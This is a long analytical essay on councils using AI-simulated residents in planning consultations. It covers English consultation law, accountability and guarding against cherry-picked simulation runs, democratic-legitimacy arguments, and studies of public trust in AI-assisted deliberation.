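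Staff can probably run a simulation in private without triggering the Gunning criteria. In the Court of Appeal's *Liberty -v- Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2025), a civil liberties group complained that ministers had discussed new protest rules with the police but not with protesters. The court held that these talks were not a formal consultation, and that a process must be judged by its purpose and character. Herbert Smith Freehills' *Another twist in the consultation case law* points out that a process may well be a formal consultation if it gathers views for and against a proposal from a range of affected people. So if staff invite real renters, homeowners and builders to correct the agents' arguments about a draft, they may have begun a consultation, and would then have to run it fairly, including when choosing whom to invite.

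British public bodies must also have due regard to equality before they make a decision. The Consultation Institute warns that an equality assessment with undetected AI errors may not meet that duty. A council would be taking this risk if it used persona agents to work out how a plan would affect disabled residents, because models can badly misjudge particular groups.

### Who answers for an error

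Suppose a supplier updates the model behind a city's simulation without telling anyone, and the new agents favor apartment buildings much more than the old ones did. The planner who runs the simulation skips the tests because the old version passed them. A senior official then tells the council that residents broadly support the plan, and the council adopts it. The supplier, the planner, the official or the council could have prevented the mistake.

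The decision is the council's, so the council would have to answer for it in an English court, even if it had acted on bad advice. The High Court quashed a permission for 132 flats because the officials' report was misleading, according to Local Government Lawyer's *High Court quashes planning permission for 132-flat scheme over misleading officers’ report*. The councillors also answer to voters, as Lakewood's did, and the planner and the official answer to their employer.

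The supplier of a simulation may not be accountable to anyone. Weinberg (2026) writes in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* that public institutions buying AI tools for deliberation commonly lack technical staff, sign contracts whose accountability clauses are unenforceable, and waive or barely use their right to audit the software. Buyers also have no established certification to ask for. A city can at least insist on a fixed model version, notice of any change, and the right to inspect and publish prompts and results. But the council cannot transfer its duty to consult to the supplier by contract.

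A court won't overturn a decision for every error. EconoTimes' *UK High Court Dismisses Challenge After CPS Record Cites Nonexistent Case* describes a criminal case in which an official record cited a court ruling that doesn't exist, possibly because of an AI search summary. The High Court still dismissed the challenge because the prosecutor's explanation didn't affect the outcome. In consultation cases, a claimant who alleges unfairness has to show that the process as a whole went "clearly and radically wrong", Local Government Lawyer reports. A judge might therefore ask whether a faulty simulation affected the plan, and nobody could answer unless staff had recorded what they changed because of it.

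People who respond to a real consultation know what they wrote, which is a safeguard that a simulation lacks. Lambeth Council in London failed to consider a 53-page submission about a scheme to limit traffic in West Dulwich. A group representing around 1,000 residents and businesses sued and won, according to Particle.news' *High Court Rules Lambeth Council Acted Unlawfully in West Dulwich LTN Consultation*. The judge called the council's summary of the consultation a "masterclass in selective partial reporting".

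The safeguard works even when a council uses AI to read the responses. One council's pilot missed some of them, according to The Consultation Institute, but the people who sent them could still have complained. If staff delete an agent's 53-page objection, however, nobody outside the office will know it existed.

### How to get a favourable run for five dollars

Staff can also mislead a council without deleting anything, by running a simulation several times and reporting the run they like. Suppose each run has a 30% chance of favouring the plan. The chance that at least one of ten runs favours it is

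$$1-(1-0.3)^{10}\approx 0.97$$

At the earlier price of 49 cents a run, ten runs cost about $5 and would almost certainly produce at least one favourable transcript. A council that saw all ten would expect about three in favour, with only a 5% chance of six or more.

The formula assumes the runs are independent, so it doesn't hold when staff set a model's randomness to zero. Staff could still get the result they want by changing the model. In the simulated Chicago referendum, for example, GPT-4o's and Claude's agents usually chose different sales taxes. An official who wanted either result could have picked the model that gave it and truthfully reported every run. Three models, four prompts and two ways of counting votes give 24 possible set-ups. If each had an independent 5% chance of a misleading result in the plan's favour, the chance of finding at least one such result would be 71%.

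All of this can happen without bad faith. A planner who gets a strange result will naturally look for a mistake in the prompt, fix it and run the simulation again, but has no reason to look for one when the result is as expected.

The remedy is to register the simulation beforehand. Staff write down the question, the model, the personas and prompts, the number of runs and the rule for counting the results. They give this to someone outside the planning team, such as the city clerk, before the first official run, and afterwards they publish every run, including any that failed or looked odd. They can do as many trial runs as they like before registering, provided they log them and label them as trials.

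The number of runs matters less when staff use a simulation only to find objections, because they can check an objection whichever run it came from. They should still publish every run, so that others can see which objections they passed over.

A register depends on honest entries, so the clerk should compare it with the supplier's usage records. If staff had registered ten runs but made 40, the usage records would show it. This check wouldn't catch runs on somebody's private account or cover a developer who brings the council a single favourable simulation. The council can ask developers for the same register and usage records, and give little weight to a simulation submitted without them.

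### A record that outsiders can check

The published record should let a resident who distrusts the planning department work out what the department did. The table gives invented examples of what the record might contain for a simulation about parking rules.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Purpose and limits | To find objections to the draft parking rules. It doesn't estimate how many residents hold them. |
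| Model | Name, exact version, settings and dates of use |
| Personas and sources | Eight personas built from survey replies, and four that staff wrote without data |
| Prompts and brief | Full text, including every fact the agents received |
| Runs | 20 registered and 20 completed, with all transcripts attached, plus six trial runs |
| Tests passed | The agents raised 14 of the 20 main objections from an earlier consultation. |
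| Tests failed | One prompt without personas found 13 of them. |
| Changes to the plan | Staff added a parking space per home on streets without sidewalks, after objections in runs 4 and 11 and a site visit. |
| Objections refused | Each one, with the reason |
| Corrections | Three renters said that their persona worried too little about eviction. Staff rewrote it, repeated all the runs and kept the originals. |
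| Responsible official | Name and post |

The failed test is the most useful entry here because it suggests that the discussion added almost nothing to what a single question would have produced. Staff would be tempted to leave it out, so they should register the tests along with the runs. They should also state the simulation's purpose. eWEEK warns that simulations can drift into being proxies for the public because they are convenient, and a written limit on their use makes it easier to challenge someone who later quotes a list of objections as if it were a poll.

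English law doesn't always require a council to publish all of this. The UK Supreme Court quoted an earlier ruling that a consulting authority needn't publicise every submission it receives or disclose all its advice. But according to Landmark Chambers' *Court quashes large Birmingham housing scheme*, Birmingham's council agreed in January 2026 that a court should quash permission for a large housing scheme because the council hadn't made a full financial assessment available for inspection. If officials rely on a simulation in their advice to councillors, a claimant could argue that residents are entitled to inspect the simulation too.

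The Consultation Institute says that an auditor of a real consultation should be able to trace each theme in an AI summary back to the exact words people used. Even with a complete record of a simulation, an auditor can trace an objection only to a model's output and perhaps a survey reply, and can't ask the agent what the objection meant.

The groups that a simulation portrays therefore need a chance to correct how it portrays them. Weinberg recommends showing participants how an AI tool categorised their input and letting them flag misrepresentations. Consultation Guru's *AI can hear what is said. But who is it listening to…?* (2026) describes software called Dembrane that already does something similar with live discussions. It analyses conversations while people are still in the room, so that they can challenge its interpretation. The people portrayed in a simulation did not take part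 in the discussion, so the city has to find some of them, pay them for their time and show them the persona and what it said.

Three renters can't speak for all renters, and they may disagree about what is wrong. The city can record the disagreement instead of deciding who is right. It should collect corrections before the registered runs where it can, because a group that has seen the result might ask for whatever change would reverse it. If a correction comes later, staff should repeat all the runs and publish both sets.

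A criminal case shows how far a portrayal can differ from the person it represents. A police officer gave Microsoft Copilot a victim's interview and asked for the most "tear-jerking" statement possible, to secure the highest sentence. *AI-generated statements condemned by the Court of Appeal* (Dolan and Hill, 2026) reports that the court condemned this in September 2026. Because the statement drew on what the victim had really said, its aim was much clearer from the officer's prompt than from the statement itself. A planner could slant an agent built from a real interview in the same way, and the slant might not be visible in the finished speech, which is a good reason to publish the prompts.

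### A timetable with room for residents

A simulation is most useful before a draft exists, and a consultation has to begin while the draft can still change. For a rezoning like Lakewood's, the two could fit together as follows:

1. Before drafting, the city announces that it is reviewing the rules. It asks residents which problems matter to them and which groups a simulation should portray. Staff register the runs.
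2. Over the next few weeks, staff run the simulation on several options. They check the agents' factual claims on maps and on site, and people from the portrayed groups correct the personas.
3. The city publishes a draft, the options it dropped, its reasons and the record so far. It says which parts of the draft it is most willing to change.
4. Residents get at least the full comment period that the law sets, with hearings. They can criticise the simulation as well as the plan.
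5. Staff report the residents' comments separately from the simulated objections and point out what the agents missed. They revise the draft.
6. The council decides and publishes its reasons, and staff complete the record.

The fifth step should include time for real changes. If the council votes a week after the hearing, staff can do little in response to comments beyond recording them. A large revision may also raise the question of whether to consult again. Laird notes in *Public Law Case Update Q2 2025* that English law recognises situations with no general duty to do so. However, people newly affected by the revision may not have had a chance to respond.

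Staff shouldn't rerun the agents during the fifth step to find out whether residents' objections are widely shared, because that would use the simulation as a poll when it may have passed tests only for finding arguments. Consultation Guru has doubts about relying on small AI-assisted discussions for difficult final decisions, even when the participants are real, and considers it essential that people with highly specific interests can take part when those decisions are made.

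The officials who weigh the comments also need to read them. If an AI tool has shaped the analysis or the recommendation, The Consultation Institute asks whether the body can still show that a human gave the comments conscientious consideration. A dated note of which officials read which comments, and what the officials changed as a result, would help. A council that doesn't have time both to do this and to run a simulation should drop the simulation, because no law requires it to run one.

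## Whether a simulated discussion can make a decision legitimate

So far, the main reason for not relying on simulated residents has been that they are inaccurate. Jang and colleagues see their own results as a reason not to let simulated participants stand in for a public in policy decisions. But models keep improving, and a council might ask whether accuracy is the only obstacle. Suppose that in August 2025 Lakewood's council had bought a simulation that always correctly predicted what residents would say. If the council had acted on the result without consulting anyone, would residents have had as much reason to accept the decision as if they had taken part? This question is about normative legitimacy, not perceived legitimacy.

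The simulation could predict how residents would vote in April, when most of them wouldn't have read the 400-page code, or what they would think after a weekend of studying it and discussing it with their neighbours. Perhaps 62% would vote for repeal in April, but 55% would support the code after the weekend. Nobody could check the second prediction, because the weekend would never take place. Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026), in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*, describe this as a basic difficulty in validating simulations. The assumption that the simulation is perfectly accurate therefore goes beyond what any test could show.

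### Better plans, and the alternative of asking nobody

Defenders of simulation can argue that a zoning code exists to serve the people who live under it, and that a council will make fewer mistakes if it knows what those people need and where a plan would hurt them. Who speaks at a hearing depends partly on who has a free evening, but a perfect simulation would include everyone and count a renter who works nights as much as a retired homeowner. Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, oppose AI representatives, but they grant that politicians often represent voters badly and that a well-made agent could follow a person's preferences more faithfully.

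Defenders can also compare the simulation with what would happen without it. Arbel (2025) makes this argument about law in *The Generative Reasonable Person*. Judges and regulators often have to decide how an ordinary person would understand an advertisement or a contract, and they usually guess or use old data. When the US Federal Trade Commission reviewed its rules on "Made in USA" labels, it relied on a 25-year-old survey.

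Arbel had language models repeat three published experiments on ordinary people's judgments, producing about 10,000 simulated answers. In one experiment, a customer is told there is no fee and is then charged one that appears only in the fine print. Like the human participants, all eight models answered that a court would probably enforce the fee, gave a lower rating to whether the customer had agreed to it, and gave the lowest rating to its fairness. The models were better at identifying what matters to people than at estimating how much it matters. Arbel argues that a simulation is a reasonable compromise if an agency would otherwise consult nobody, or would run a process that commercial or political interests could capture.

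The argument is weaker for a rezoning. Arbel concedes that the case for real consultation grows when the stakes are high or when a decision could deeply affect minority groups, and a rezoning often meets both conditions. Arbel also thinks simulation raises the fewest problems of legitimacy when a legal test depends only on what people believe or understand, such as whether residents would misread a notice about parking permits. Deciding whether to allow triplexes takes more than that, because even with a perfect record of everyone's opinion, the council would still have to weigh a homeowner's parking against a renter's chance of a home.

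A comparison with doing nothing can show that a council is better informed with a simulation than without one, but it can't show that the council has consulted its residents.

### Nobody appointed the agents

Lazar and Manuali hold that a procedure to which every citizen has an equal right to contribute should control all use of state power. Citizens use it to authorise officials to act for them and to hold those officials to account. Authorising someone is an act, so predicting that citizens would do it is not the same as their doing it. Similarly, a customer owes a bank nothing until she signs a loan agreement, even if the bank knows for certain that she would sign.

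Sometimes it matters what a person would have said. Doctors may operate on an unconscious patient who would surely have agreed, but only because they can't ask her. Lakewood can ask its current residents but not the people who will move there in ten years, so the argument from authorisation is weakest for those future residents. An accurate simulation of their needs would be better than ignoring them, but the council would still be accountable for how it used the information.

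A council could reply that it doesn't need authority from the agents because it already has authority from voters. A councillor who reads a simulated debate before voting is still using the power voters gave her, just as if she had read a book. This is a good reply as long as she gives her own reasons for her vote, but it fails if she tells the public that residents have approved the plan, because they haven't.

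Voters could also authorise the simulation itself, for example through a referendum that lets it settle zoning disputes until they vote to end the arrangement. According to Lafont (2020), in *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, the political theorist Jane Mansbridge seems to hold that deference isn't blind if people choose whom to defer to and can take the power back. Lafont replies that, by this standard, people who let a dictator make every decision would live in a democracy as long as they could revoke that power later. The comparison is harsh, since many democracies let an independent central bank set interest rates. But elected politicians usually give the bank a narrow goal, such as low inflation, and there is no comparable goal for zoning disputes about who should live next to whom.

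### Persuading the agents instead of the residents

Lafont first developed her argument against proposals to let mini-publics make binding decisions. Lafont (2017), in *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?*, grants that random selection makes a mini-public representative of the population, and that information and discussion improve its members' opinions. But she argues that once the members have changed their minds, they no longer think as the rest of the population does, so they can't claim to speak for it. They could claim to be better informed, but experts might be better informed still, and it would then be unclear why ordinary people should vote on anything. For Lafont, the key question is "whether the counterfactual or the actual people should rule".

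Her argument rests on the premise that laws coerce people, so citizens owe one another reasons for them that everyone could accept. In a simulated weekend of discussion, only the agents hear those reasons. Suppose a Lakewood homeowner opposes triplexes, and the simulation correctly predicts that the weekend would change the homeowner's mind. The council passes the code because of predictions like this one. When a triplex goes up next door, she still opposes them because nobody has talked to her, and she will probably sign the petition for a referendum.

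Lafont expects this kind of backlash. The philosopher Philip Pettit proposed taking criminal sentencing away from politicians who exploit public anger and giving it to a commission partly made up of ordinary citizens. Lafont answers that a question stays open to manipulation if a small group decides it for everyone else, whereas campaigning for the death penalty would fail in European countries where an overwhelming majority has already settled the question. She concludes that the quickest way to better outcomes is the long process of public participation.

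Perfect accuracy would answer part of this objection. In her later essay, Lafont calls deference politically blind when people have no reason to expect the decision to match the one they would reach themselves with the relevant information. People who know very little about an issue can still avoid blind deference, for example by following the advice of an organisation that shares their values. A resident who knew that her agent always reached the conclusion she would have reached would have an excellent reason to trust it. But the council would follow the majority of the agents. If 55% of them favoured the code, the other 45% would represent people who would still oppose it after a weekend of study.

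Lafont also considers two cases from the philosopher Robert Goodin. In one, a citizen accepts majority decisions because majority rule gets her what she wants more often than any other rule. Lafont agrees that this isn't blind deference. In the other, a citizen accepts them because majorities are usually correct. Lafont calls this blind, because a correct decision may conflict with the citizen's own values. By the same reasoning, residents could defer to a simulation because it tends to give them what they want, but not because it produces good plans. Many people would find this too strict and would be happy with the good plans, but they would still have to explain what the council owes the homeowner, who has to live with the code and has heard no argument for it.

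### What residents get from taking part

Lazar and Manuali object even to AI representatives that produce perfect results, because some of what they value in democracy comes from taking part. They count political participation as part of a good life, and they think it matters that people change their minds by dealing directly with those who disagree with them. For example, two neighbours who work out a compromise over parking may get to know each other and find the next dispute easier, a benefit they would miss if their agents reached the same compromise for them.

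Taking part in a transparent procedure also gives the losers a reason to accept defeat. Anyone can understand a majority vote, and the code's supporters in Lakewood could see how they had lost the referendum. Nobody can see in the same way how a language model reaches its verdict. Even if the verdict were always right, the losing side would have to trust someone else's assurance that it was.

The opportunity to attend a hearing has value even for people who rarely use it. A resident who ignores ten rezonings can attend the hearing on the eleventh, which affects her street, unless a simulation has replaced it. A defender of simulation could reply that most people don't take part anyway. About two-thirds of Lakewood's registered voters didn't vote in the referendum, and on this view someone who would never have gone to a hearing loses nothing when the city simulates one. Low turnout alone doesn't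 make a decision illegitimate, but the reply doesn't account for people who would attend occasionally.

Lazar and Manuali would keep language models out of formal decisions but use them to help citizens find, translate and simplify information. A tool that explained Lakewood's code in plain Spanish would fit this description, since it would help more people take part. Lazar and Manuali also think models could become good enough to summarise consultation responses.

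### Publics that outlast a meeting

Simulation may also rest on a mistaken picture of how people form political opinions. The American philosopher John Dewey thought of a public as people who share a problem, recognise it and act together to deal with it. On this view, people form many of their preferences in unions, churches, tenants' groups and parties. They also learn to bargain there, and they accept losing because they expect another chance to win.

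This can be slow. When the United States revised its rules for allocating donated kidneys, doctors and scientists dominated the debate until they had to include patients and donors' families. It took a decade to reach a compromise that most participants could accept. A perfect simulation might have predicted the compromise on the first day, but none of the groups would have agreed to it, so none would have had to defend it to their members. In Lakewood, opponents of the code had to organise, collect signatures and campaign. The council can negotiate with the groups that emerged, which it couldn't do with a set of predictions.

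Organised groups don't represent everyone. People with time and money find it easier to organise, and a determined homeowners' association can keep apartments out of a neighbourhood for years. A simulation that accurately showed what unorganised renters need could help correct this. The city should give the results to renters as well as to its planners, so that renters can use them to organise.

Greater accuracy also increases the danger of misuse. Luo and colleagues warn that a government could use an accurate simulation of immigrant communities to design better services or plan more effective deportations. Similarly, a planning department with a perfect model of its residents could search for the wording that would provoke the fewest objections, or for the street whose residents are least likely to fight a waste depot.

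Luo and colleagues would therefore forbid simulating a population without its participation. They want the people affected to help choose the scenarios and the outcomes to measure before anyone builds the model, and to be able to contest the results afterwards. They also fear that a simulation can make a dispute about values look like a technical question. That would make it harder for most residents to take part, because they can argue about whether parking matters more than housing but not about a modelling team's methods.

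### Polls, forecasts and mini-publics

If these objections ruled out every use of simulation, they would also rule out opinion polls, which most people accept. Nobody authorises poll respondents to speak for them, and answering a pollster hardly counts as political participation. Polls are acceptable because they inform decisions without making them. Lafont agrees that ordinary polls can show more or less reliably what people think. Lakewood's council could have used a perfect forecast of the April vote much as it would use a poll, for example as a reason to delay the code and talk to its opponents.

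A prediction of what residents would think after a weekend of discussion differs from a poll because it describes opinions that many of them don't currently hold. Nobody has given the predicted answers, whereas a pollster can show that, for example, 400 people gave the reported ones.

Residents also rely on expert forecasts that they don't understand, such as a traffic engineer's estimate of how many cars a new building will bring. Lafont does not object to this kind of informational shortcut, but she rejects experts deciding in place of citizens, according to *Juridicocratic Shortcuts to the Long Participatory Road of Democracy?*, a review of her book. A simulation that estimates car ownership is like the engineer's forecast. A simulation that reports what residents want is different, because residents can speak for themselves on that subject and are free to change their minds after the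 council has read the report.

Lafont's argument applies to a binding mini-public as much as to a binding simulation. Anyone who would let a citizens' jury decide a rezoning must reject her argument, and needs another reason to treat a simulation differently. One is that everyone had a chance of being selected for the jury. Its members will also have to live with the result, and they can explain to their neighbours why they voted as they did.

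Lafont would use mini-publics to reopen debates instead of settling them. If a representative group studies an issue and comes to share a minority's view, the minority can use this as evidence when trying to persuade the majority. In principle, a perfect simulation could provide the same evidence. But Lafont thinks the public would first have to know that the participants were independent and had received balanced information. People would find that easier to believe about 100 fellow residents than about software the planning department had bought.

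### Agents that residents instruct

The objections are weaker when each agent speaks for a real person who appointed it. Low, Duys and colleagues (2026), in *HABERMOLT*, describe a public website that works this way:

1. The agent interviews its user and keeps a written memory of the user's views.
2. At intervals set by the user, the agent checks which discussions are open and joins those it has enough information for. The user doesn't have to be present or even know about the discussion.
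3. The agent writes a short opinion for the user. It can also propose a statement for the whole group to adopt, and it ranks all the statements that agents have proposed.
4. The website combines the rankings by the Schulze method, which compares every pair of statements head to head, and names a winner.
5. The user can edit or withdraw what the agent wrote, and the website then recalculates the result. A weekly email points out the contribution most likely to have misrepresented the user.

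When Low and colleagues wrote their report, the site had 159 agents, which had given 2,404 opinions in 140 discussions. The agents tended to sound alike when they wrote from memory. On a scale where identical texts score 1, the average similarity between these opinions in the same discussion was 0.745. When agents first interviewed their users about the topic, the average was 0.649, although they wrote only 33 opinions this way. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with the same phrase. Agents with longer memories did not write more distinctive opinions.

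Users seldom corrected their agents. Of the 91 users whose agents ran on the site itself and had submitted an opinion, only 8 had revised one. The others may have been satisfied or may never have looked. Correcting an agent's memory affects only future discussions, so earlier mistakes remain unless the user finds each one.

The winning statements were also vague. Two language models acting as judges gave them average scores of 1.5 and 2.2 out of 5 for how easily a policymaker could act on them. The judges also rated the site's method the best of the ten tested at producing statements that represented the participants. More specific statements were easier to act on but represented the group less well, and a planning body would face the same trade-off.

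Agents may also give their users unequal influence. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) reports on 5,947 discussions in which agents spoke for simulated people and divided a budget among four priorities. The final budget was closer to a person's wishes if that person's agent had been told to write longer messages, cooperate less or state its preferred figures. Agents also had more influence if they spoke later, or if they ran on Claude Opus 5 rather than one of four other models. If this also happens in planning, a developer who can pay for a better model and expert instructions would have an advantage over a renter using a free model.

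Anthis and colleagues then tested the idea with 746 people, most of whom preferred to speak for themselves. People still changed their minds when an agent represented them, with their preferred budgets shifting by an average of 13.9 percentage points, compared with 15.4 points when they joined the discussion directly. But no group answered the question twice without a discussion in between, so part of each shift may be ordinary inconsistency. The people who spoke for themselves also talked only to AI agents, so the experiment can't show what they would have gained from meeting human opponents.

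A resident who appoints an agent and can dismiss it has authorised it to speak for her, much as she might authorise a lawyer. This authority becomes doubtful when the agent joins discussions she has never heard of, and it doesn't extend to neighbours who haven't appointed an agent. The interview gives her some reason to expect the agent to share her views, so relying on it isn't blind in Lafont's sense. The similar wording of so many opinions weakens that reason, though. The participation objection mostly remains, because she is absent from the discussion. Her agent also doesn't help her form a public with her neighbours, although a tenants' association could debate an issue and then instruct an agent together.

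A city could avoid most of these problems by accepting agents as drafting aids. A renter who works nights could tell an agent about her rent and her bus stop, correct the comment it writes and send it to the city under her own name. The comment would then be hers, and a planner could call her about it. Anthis and colleagues similarly recommend using agents to amplify human input rather than replace it.

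### What each argument rules out

Even a perfect simulation could have three very different roles: informing planners, counting as public input or making the decision. The table shows what each argument implies for each role.

| Argument | Informing planners | Counting as public input | Deciding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic alternative | Supports it | Supports using it as evidence of opinion when the stakes are low and the city would otherwise ask nobody | Doesn't support it |
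| Authorisation | Allows it | Rules it out unless a real person has approved what the agent says | Rules it out unless voters authorise it |
| Blind deference | Allows it | Rules it out as a substitute for giving residents reasons | Rules it out |
| Value of taking part | Allows it | Rules it out if residents lose their own chance to speak | Rules it out |
| Lasting publics | Allows it, preferably with the results open to residents' groups | Rules it out as a substitute for negotiating with those groups | Rules it out |

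A council therefore doesn't have to accept Lafont's whole theory to conclude that a simulation shouldn't make decisions. A referendum could give a simulation that authority, but the other three objections would remain.

Planners can accept all of these arguments and still learn from a simulation, provided they can defend the resulting plan without citing the agents' approval. If staff require an extra parking space because 70% of the agents supported it, residents have no reason for the requirement that they can examine, even if 70% of residents would have supported it too.

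## Public trust in decisions informed by simulated stakeholders

Residents might distrust a plan because AI was involved, even if the council used a simulation only to inform its planners and defended the plan on its merits. Experiments can help to show whether simulations reduce perceived legitimacy in this way, for example by telling people that a public decision drew on simulated residents and asking how fair they think it was. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment. The nearest studies are about AI that helps real people deliberate, speaks for people who have briefed it, or makes decisions itself.

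### The AI penalty

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, surveyed 1,850 people in Germany in February 2025. Each respondent read about six tasks involved in running a public discussion, such as summarising contributions, checking facts or translating. The researchers randomly assigned three of the tasks to AI and three to human facilitators. After each description, respondents rated their interest in joining such a session and answered five questions about its quality, including whether it would be fair and whether they trusted it.

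When AI did the task, interest was 0.30 points lower (overall average 3.95) and rated quality was 0.29 points lower (overall average 4.16). Jungherr and Rauchfleisch call this an AI penalty. The penalty is fairly small, at about 0.15 standard deviations for interest and 0.22 for quality. Respondents were especially wary of AI that summarises contributions or sorts arguments, which is how governments mostly use AI in consultations now. They minded AI fact-checking much less.

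People who saw large benefits or few risks in AI showed little or no penalty. A city that advertises its use of AI might therefore mainly put off residents who already distrust the technology, and it would get less input from them in its consultation.

The respondents were imagining sessions in which real people still deliberated, and they might have felt differently after trying one. Simulating those people is a bigger step, so the penalty could be larger, but the survey can't show whether it is.

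In a 2020 German experiment by Starke and Lünich, participants saw decisions made by AI alone as illegitimate but viewed AI that supported human decision-makers more favorably, according to *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025). Gudiño-Rosero cites a 2024 study in which more than 60% of participants would approve of giving AI 25% of the weight in political decisions and politicians 75%. The two results are compatible, since a person can accept some AI involvement and still prefer none. A council that reads a simulated debate before it votes is closer to the supporting role, as long as it also hears from residents.

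### Being represented by an agent, and losing

The 746 Americans in the experiment by Anthis and colleagues tried three ways of dividing a budget for AI safety. They spoke for themselves, were represented by an agent, and gave an interview to a single model, which combined it with four simulated interviews and wrote the budget itself. Their average satisfaction was 7.6 out of 10 when they spoke for themselves, 6.9 when an agent represented them and 6.1 with the single model. They rated the first two methods about equally fair, and both fairer than the single model, by 0.30 and 0.25 standard deviations respectively. They split evenly when asked to compare being represented by an agent with a discussion among humans, which the experiment didn't include.

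These results are somewhat encouraging for simulation, because participants were fairly satisfied even when the others in the discussion were artificial. But each participant had contributed a view, whereas a resident who learns that the council has simulated her neighbourhood may have contributed nothing. The budget was also only an exercise, and 80% were moderately or extremely worried that someone could manipulate such a system.

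People tend to judge a process more harshly when they lose, so in *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) told every participant that the decision had gone against their vote. The 181 participants, all Americans, had voted on three workplace policies, such as a $30 minimum wage. Before learning the decision, some of them explored a display of other people's views. They could listen to recordings of those people describing their experiences and see a model's estimate of how likely each person was to support the policy.

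Among participants who hadn't been interviewed, the display increased trust in the decision by 0.71 standard deviations and understanding of it by 0.77. Willingness to comply rose by 0.34 and the feeling of being heard by 0.29, though these two estimates are less certain. Support for the policies did not measurably change. Among participants whom an AI had first interviewed for 45 minutes, the display increased trust by only about 0.18 standard deviations. Fulay and colleagues suggest that the interviewed participants felt more invested and so reacted more strongly to losing. If so, the residents who put the most work into a consultation may be the hardest for a council to satisfy.

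Hearing recordings of real people seems to have helped participants trust the process. One participant suspected that the vote percentages were invented until the display played their own recording. Another, who had no display, wondered whether the other participants existed. A city can't reassure people that simulated residents are real, but it could play recordings of the people whose interviews it used to build them.

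The experiment also shows that people can trust a process more without good reason. The researchers chose which profiles each participant saw so that average support would match the announced result. A supporter of the $30 minimum wage, for example, saw a group that mostly opposed it. Trust rose even though the researchers had arranged both the result and the public opinion that seemed to support it. A planning department could mislead people in the same way with a well-designed display of simulated residents.

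### The Lausanne experiment

In the *Beyond the Townhall* experiment, 200 people (195 in an earlier version of the study) played citizens of a fictional city who had to vote on a street redesign. The proposal was based on a real project in Lausanne, Switzerland, but most participants lived in the UK. Researchers at ETH Zurich made a digital model of Lausanne's city centre from a drone scan and replaced some of the parking with bike lanes, trees and benches.

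About half the participants moved along the street in short 360-degree videos, with narration that tied each fact to something they could see. The others received the same information as text and still images. Everyone then wrote down what they remembered, talked to two AI agents and voted, with the option of sending comments to the city. One agent, Flo, answered questions from a fixed set of facts, and the other, Gustavo, asked people to consider trade-offs and other people's views.

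The video group remembered more: they wrote 22 words on average, compared with 16 in the text group, and got more of the figures right. In their conversations with Gustavo, 63% named someone who would benefit from the redesign, compared with 44% of the text group. They were also more likely to send the city a positive comment (68% against 53%). But 97% of the video group and 95% of the text group voted to approve the project, and with approval that high, the experiment had little chance of detecting an effect on the vote.

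Just over half of the participants (53%) had high trust in the agents' information. Some found the agents neutral, while one compared them to a "salesperson" for the project. Both groups had access to the same agents, so the experiment compares video with text and can't show whether the agents affected people's trust in the decision.

The conversations did reveal a gap in the briefing materials, which were modelled on the official consultation documents and didn't mention cost or construction time. Of the participants, 36% asked Flo about the cost and 15% about the construction time. The city couldn't have learned from a simulated audience how many people wanted this information.

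Newspaper readers' comments on the real project were mostly hostile. The researchers suggest that the design of comment sections is partly to blame, but the commenters also had more at stake. A Lausanne shopkeeper could lose customers along with the parking spaces, whereas the participants were paid online workers whose commutes and property the project didn't affect. The researchers call this the most important limit on their results. The participants were also real people getting help from AI, so their reactions don't show how residents would feel about a city that simulated them.

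### What residents object to in the data-centre disputes

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten American states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres and chose to limit development in 40 of them. In Trenton, Ohio, about 80% approved a ban on data centres that draw more than 25 megawatts. These unofficial results are from Tom Sanchez's *What the tsunami of votes against data centers can teach planners* in Planetizen. Residents had started most of the campaigns, since 31 of the 38 measures on a September list had qualified through citizens' petitions. By early October, there had also been 42 attempts to remove a total of 80 local officials from office over data-centre projects.

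People may vote against data centres because they don't want one nearby, rather than because they object to how they were consulted. Sanchez suspects that residents often organise because the ordinary process seems closed to them, or because they don't know it exists. There is some direct evidence of this from Palm Beach County, Florida. In December 2025 a proposed data centre called Project Tango appeared on the county commission's consent agenda, a list of items that commissioners expect to pass quickly and without controversy. Residents objected and asked for "the real information". In July 2026, after a meeting that lasted more than 12 hours, the commissioners rejected the project by five votes to one. The developer's project manager says the company met every transparency requirement, but by October the public still didn't know who would have used the building.

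The Palm Beach residents objected to a lack of information and to officials treating the project as routine. Sanchez doesn't think AI caused the frustration behind the votes. Nobody asked these voters about simulated residents, so the results can't show how they would view the practice. Planning departments can still learn from Project Tango that meeting the formal requirements may not satisfy people who want basic facts about a project. Sanchez also points out that AI has made public comments easier to fake, while a ballot comes from a registered voter and counts only once.

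### Telling residents about the simulation

Some residents may trust a decision less if the city tells them it used a simulation, and less still if the city hides the simulation and they find out. The evidence for the first effect is indirect and comes mainly from the German survey, in which people rated a discussion lower when they read that AI helped to run it. A polling company's co-founder quoted by the New Statesman also says that some people refuse to talk to AI interviewers.

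The second effect is plausible, but the only evidence for it here is an example. When it emerged that Axios had published Aaru's simulated figures on trust in doctors as if they came from real people, critics said that readers could have been misled. The case shows that exposure can bring criticism, but not how much trust Axios lost. In a commentary on the case for the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy in Singapore, Shane Pereira and Elvin Xing imagine a government telling people that it didn't ask for their views because a model had predicted them. They expect many people would wonder whether anyone had really listened. Gallup, which is itself testing simulated respondents, acknowledges that the technology could erode public trust.

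Suppose that disclosure lowers trust by *a*, that exposure after concealment lowers it by *c*, and that the chance of exposure is *q*. On average, concealment does less damage to trust whenever

$$qc<a$$

If *a* is 0.22 standard deviations, as for rated quality in the German survey, and the chance of exposure is 50%, disclosure is better for trust if exposure would lower trust by more than 0.44 standard deviations. If the chance is only 10%, exposure would have to lower it by more than 2.2, an enormous drop. A city that expected not to be found out could therefore conclude that secrecy was better for trust. The stronger reason for disclosure is that residents can't challenge a simulation they don't know about.

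People in the 2020 German experiment preferred AI in a supporting role, so residents might react better if the disclosure says that staff used agents to look for objections and then held the usual hearings. A city should say this only if it is true.

### An experiment that would settle the question

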